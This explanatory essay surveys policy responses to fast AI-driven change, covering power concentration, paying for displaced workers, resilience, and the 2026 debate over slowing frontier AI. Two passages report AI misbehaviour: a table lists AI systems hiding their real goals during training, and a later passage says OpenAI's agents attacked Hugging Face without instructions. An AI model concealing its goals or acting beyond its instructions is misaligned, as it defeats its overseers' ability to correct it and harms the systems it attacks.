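MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that the first countries or companies to benefit from advanced AI could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. They could buy up scarce minerals, file patents on an enormous scale, or influence the rules everyone else has to follow.

Accelerating growth would make this easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the point with two economies on the same path, one of them slightly ahead:

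size of an economy = e^(t²)

If one economy is always one unit of time ahead of another, it is e^(2t + 1) times as large, where t is the time since growth began to accelerate. The ratio is 2.7 at the start, about 20 after one unit of time, and about 150 after two. With steady growth, it would stay at 2.7.

History is less worrying than this model. Britain led the first two of Perez's technological revolutions but not the third, even though it had grown rich from cotton and railways. MacAskill and Moorhouse could reply that past leaders depended on other people. A dictator needs soldiers and officials, who might refuse to obey, but an automated army could be completely loyal.

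Countries have a reason to make agreements early, before they know which of them will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that China and the United States could each promise to share the benefits if they developed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first. A country with a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent share, but once it had won, it would have no reason to agree to one. It might also break an earlier promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very hard to make such promises credible.

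### Paying for help that never ends

Suppose helping displaced workers costs 2 per cent of national output a year for ten years after each transition begins. If there is one transition in 80 years, the cost averages 0.25 per cent of output a year, and the government can borrow the money and repay it later. If a transition begins every 20 years, the average rises to 1 per cent. If one begins every ten years, the cost is 2 per cent every year, and the government needs a permanent tax to pay for it.

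A permanent programme can also pay people sooner because its staff and systems are already in place. When Covid-19 closed businesses in 2020, Congress gave unemployed Americans an extra $600 a week. It chose a flat amount partly because many states' old computer systems could not easily calculate a different amount for each person. Retraining can also start sooner if the institutions already exist, since a college that already teaches adults can add a course much faster than a government can set up a college.

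But permanent programmes are hard to end if the next transition never comes. Even measures meant to be temporary can last a very long time. In 1842 the British prime minister Robert Peel brought back income tax for three years, and Parliament still renews it annually.

### A century of problems in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if AI brought a century of technological progress in a decade, it would also bring a century's worth of problems. They list nine kinds of challenge and add a tenth for challenges nobody has thought of yet.

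| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | AI systems that hide their real goals during training |
| Highly destructive technology | Engineered diseases, swarms of insect-sized drones |
| Concentration of power | An automated army that obeys one person |
| Values that nobody can change later | A regime that keeps copying the same loyal AI officials |
| AI agents and digital minds | Deciding who pays for harm an agent causes, and whether AI systems have rights |
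| Space | One country or company taking most of the resources beyond Earth |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that ignore safety overtaking those that don't |
| Damage to public reasoning | Cheap, persuasive arguments for false claims |
| Sharing new wealth | Huge gains that go to only a few people |

Many of these problems are not really about AI, just as most problems of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines. A ministry for AI might therefore be the wrong place to deal with them.

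But governments might not need to prepare for most of these transitions yet. A carefully written space treaty will not matter if people lose control of AI, and if they keep control, AI can help them write a better one. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument in some cases. They see little point in spending much more now on searching for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better, and they expect some technologies on their list, such as nanotechnology, to come late enough that governments can wait for AI's help.

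MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons not to leave everything to AI. People could use moderately capable AI to seize power before there is AI good enough to help prevent it, and they would then control the better AI that came later. Countries may also settle important rules early, and such rules can last for decades, as the Outer Space Treaty has for nearly 60 years. In 2025, they expected major new agreements by around 2027. Governments may also be unable to use AI's help when it arrives, because civil servants who handle sensitive information cannot easily use the best models.

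These reasons are convincing for decisions about who controls AI, but weaker for problems that would arise only in a second or third transition, when governments might have much better advice. Better advice would not remove every delay, however. Even if an AI system could draft a law in minutes, the EU's 27 member countries would still have to agree on it.

Governments would lose little by making some preparations, even if the danger never comes. For example, they could agree now on what they will do if a particular event happens. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one trigger might be AI automating half the work of machine-learning researchers. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that governments should build capacity that would be useful in many scenarios, because transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years and it is deeply uncertain what it will be able to do.

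### Preparing without a forecast

Hanson, who expects AI to take decades to have a large effect, thinks people without special expertise should not plan around particular scenarios. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, he recommends insurance against many people losing their jobs at once, and extra legal liability for AI developments that come close to self-improving agents, although he thinks this risk is small. He also thinks governments should watch economic growth and the share of people in the workforce for signs that AI is having a huge effect.

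Insurance suits a series of transitions because nobody has to predict which technology will eliminate jobs. But mass unemployment is hard to insure against because so many people claim at once. Suppose a policy pays 20,000 to anyone who loses their job. The cost per insured worker is 200 if 1 per cent of them claim in a year, and 6,000 if 30 per cent do. The insurer would need income that rises when AI replaces workers, perhaps from owning shares in AI companies.

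Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that do not depend on a forecast. They argue that nobody can give a meaningful probability for an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They therefore recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and keep functioning.

Most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor suggest would be useful whether AI turned out to be an ordinary technology or something far more dangerous. These include protecting the free press, hiring more technical experts in government, setting up early warning systems and protecting whistleblowers. They also cautiously support open release of AI models, which spreads power more widely but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They say that if AI develops differently than they expect, governments should be ready to change course on open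 release.

They oppose policies that restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become harsher over time. Relying on a few models would also create new weaknesses. In the 2000s, computer worms did great damage because so many people used Microsoft Windows. A flaw in a widely used AI model could similarly affect everything built on it.

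A more recent essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, replies to a critic who agrees that AI has so far affected the economy like a normal technology. He still thinks governments may need to restrict what companies release, because new models can unexpectedly become dangerous in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. The essay defends resilience but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

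MacAskill and Moorhouse would support many of the same measures, including more expertise in government. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about whether society could recover from the worst mistakes. Resilience is a good strategy for recoverable shocks, but it would be little use after somebody had gained permanent control of a country. Resilience also takes time to rebuild, so a government that has spent its reserves on one transition will be less resilient if another begins five years later.

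### Slowing AI down

In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They called for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The letter had 1,134 signatures at first (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

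Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
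3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believes that with today's models, even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

That might be enough time for useful research, but it is much less than the AI Act has taken. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws seem to agree that legislation alone will not be fast enough. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they asked AI companies to coordinate on slowing down and said this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

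A single delay would also do little to spread out a series of transitions. Suppose three technologies would otherwise arrive in 2030, 2036 and 2042. A two-year pause moves them to 2032, 2038 and 2044, still six years apart. Halving the pace of progress from 2026 onwards moves them to 2034, 2046 and 2058, 12 years apart. Governments would therefore have to keep progress slow for decades to get much more time between transitions.

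MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the surprising alternative of starting sooner. If researchers found more of the possible software improvements now, AI systems would have fewer left to find later, and change might peak at a slower pace. This would conflict with Amodei's plan, which aims to give safety research time now to catch up.

### Why companies and countries keep racing

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the main obstacle, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would be better off if both cooperated, but each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. The table shows this with invented scores for two companies, A and B.

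| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If the companies compete only once, both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Cooperation becomes possible if they expect to compete again and each would respond to cheating by racing from then on. With these scores, slowing down is worthwhile if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round. A series of transitions might therefore make cooperation easier, unless each company thinks that winning the first round would let it dominate the rest.

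Outside evaluators would let each company check that the others were keeping their promises. American competition law may still be a problem, since it restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei wants the government to grant exemptions. The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too, but said companies could begin without waiting for an exemption.

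Others worry about who would control the pace. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors but said a handful of organisations must not control AI. An agreement among today's leaders could protect them from new competitors and so give them more influence over later transitions. David Sacks, a technology investor, questioned Amodei's motives.

Delay also harms people. If a new treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, getting it a year later means 100,000 more deaths. Amodei takes this seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects progress to seem fast even after a slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can reliably measure the benefits people would lose from restrictions on AI, which makes it hard to judge whether any particular delay is worthwhile.

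The US government has not supported a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* was also hostile, describing the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from decisions about AI.

The first of Amodei's steps, admitting outside evaluators, is the easiest for companies to take without support from either government. METR's November review of Anthropic shows its limits, since Anthropic withheld much of the evidence from readers. A legislator who wanted to know how much time was left before the next transition would still have to rely largely on METR's judgement.
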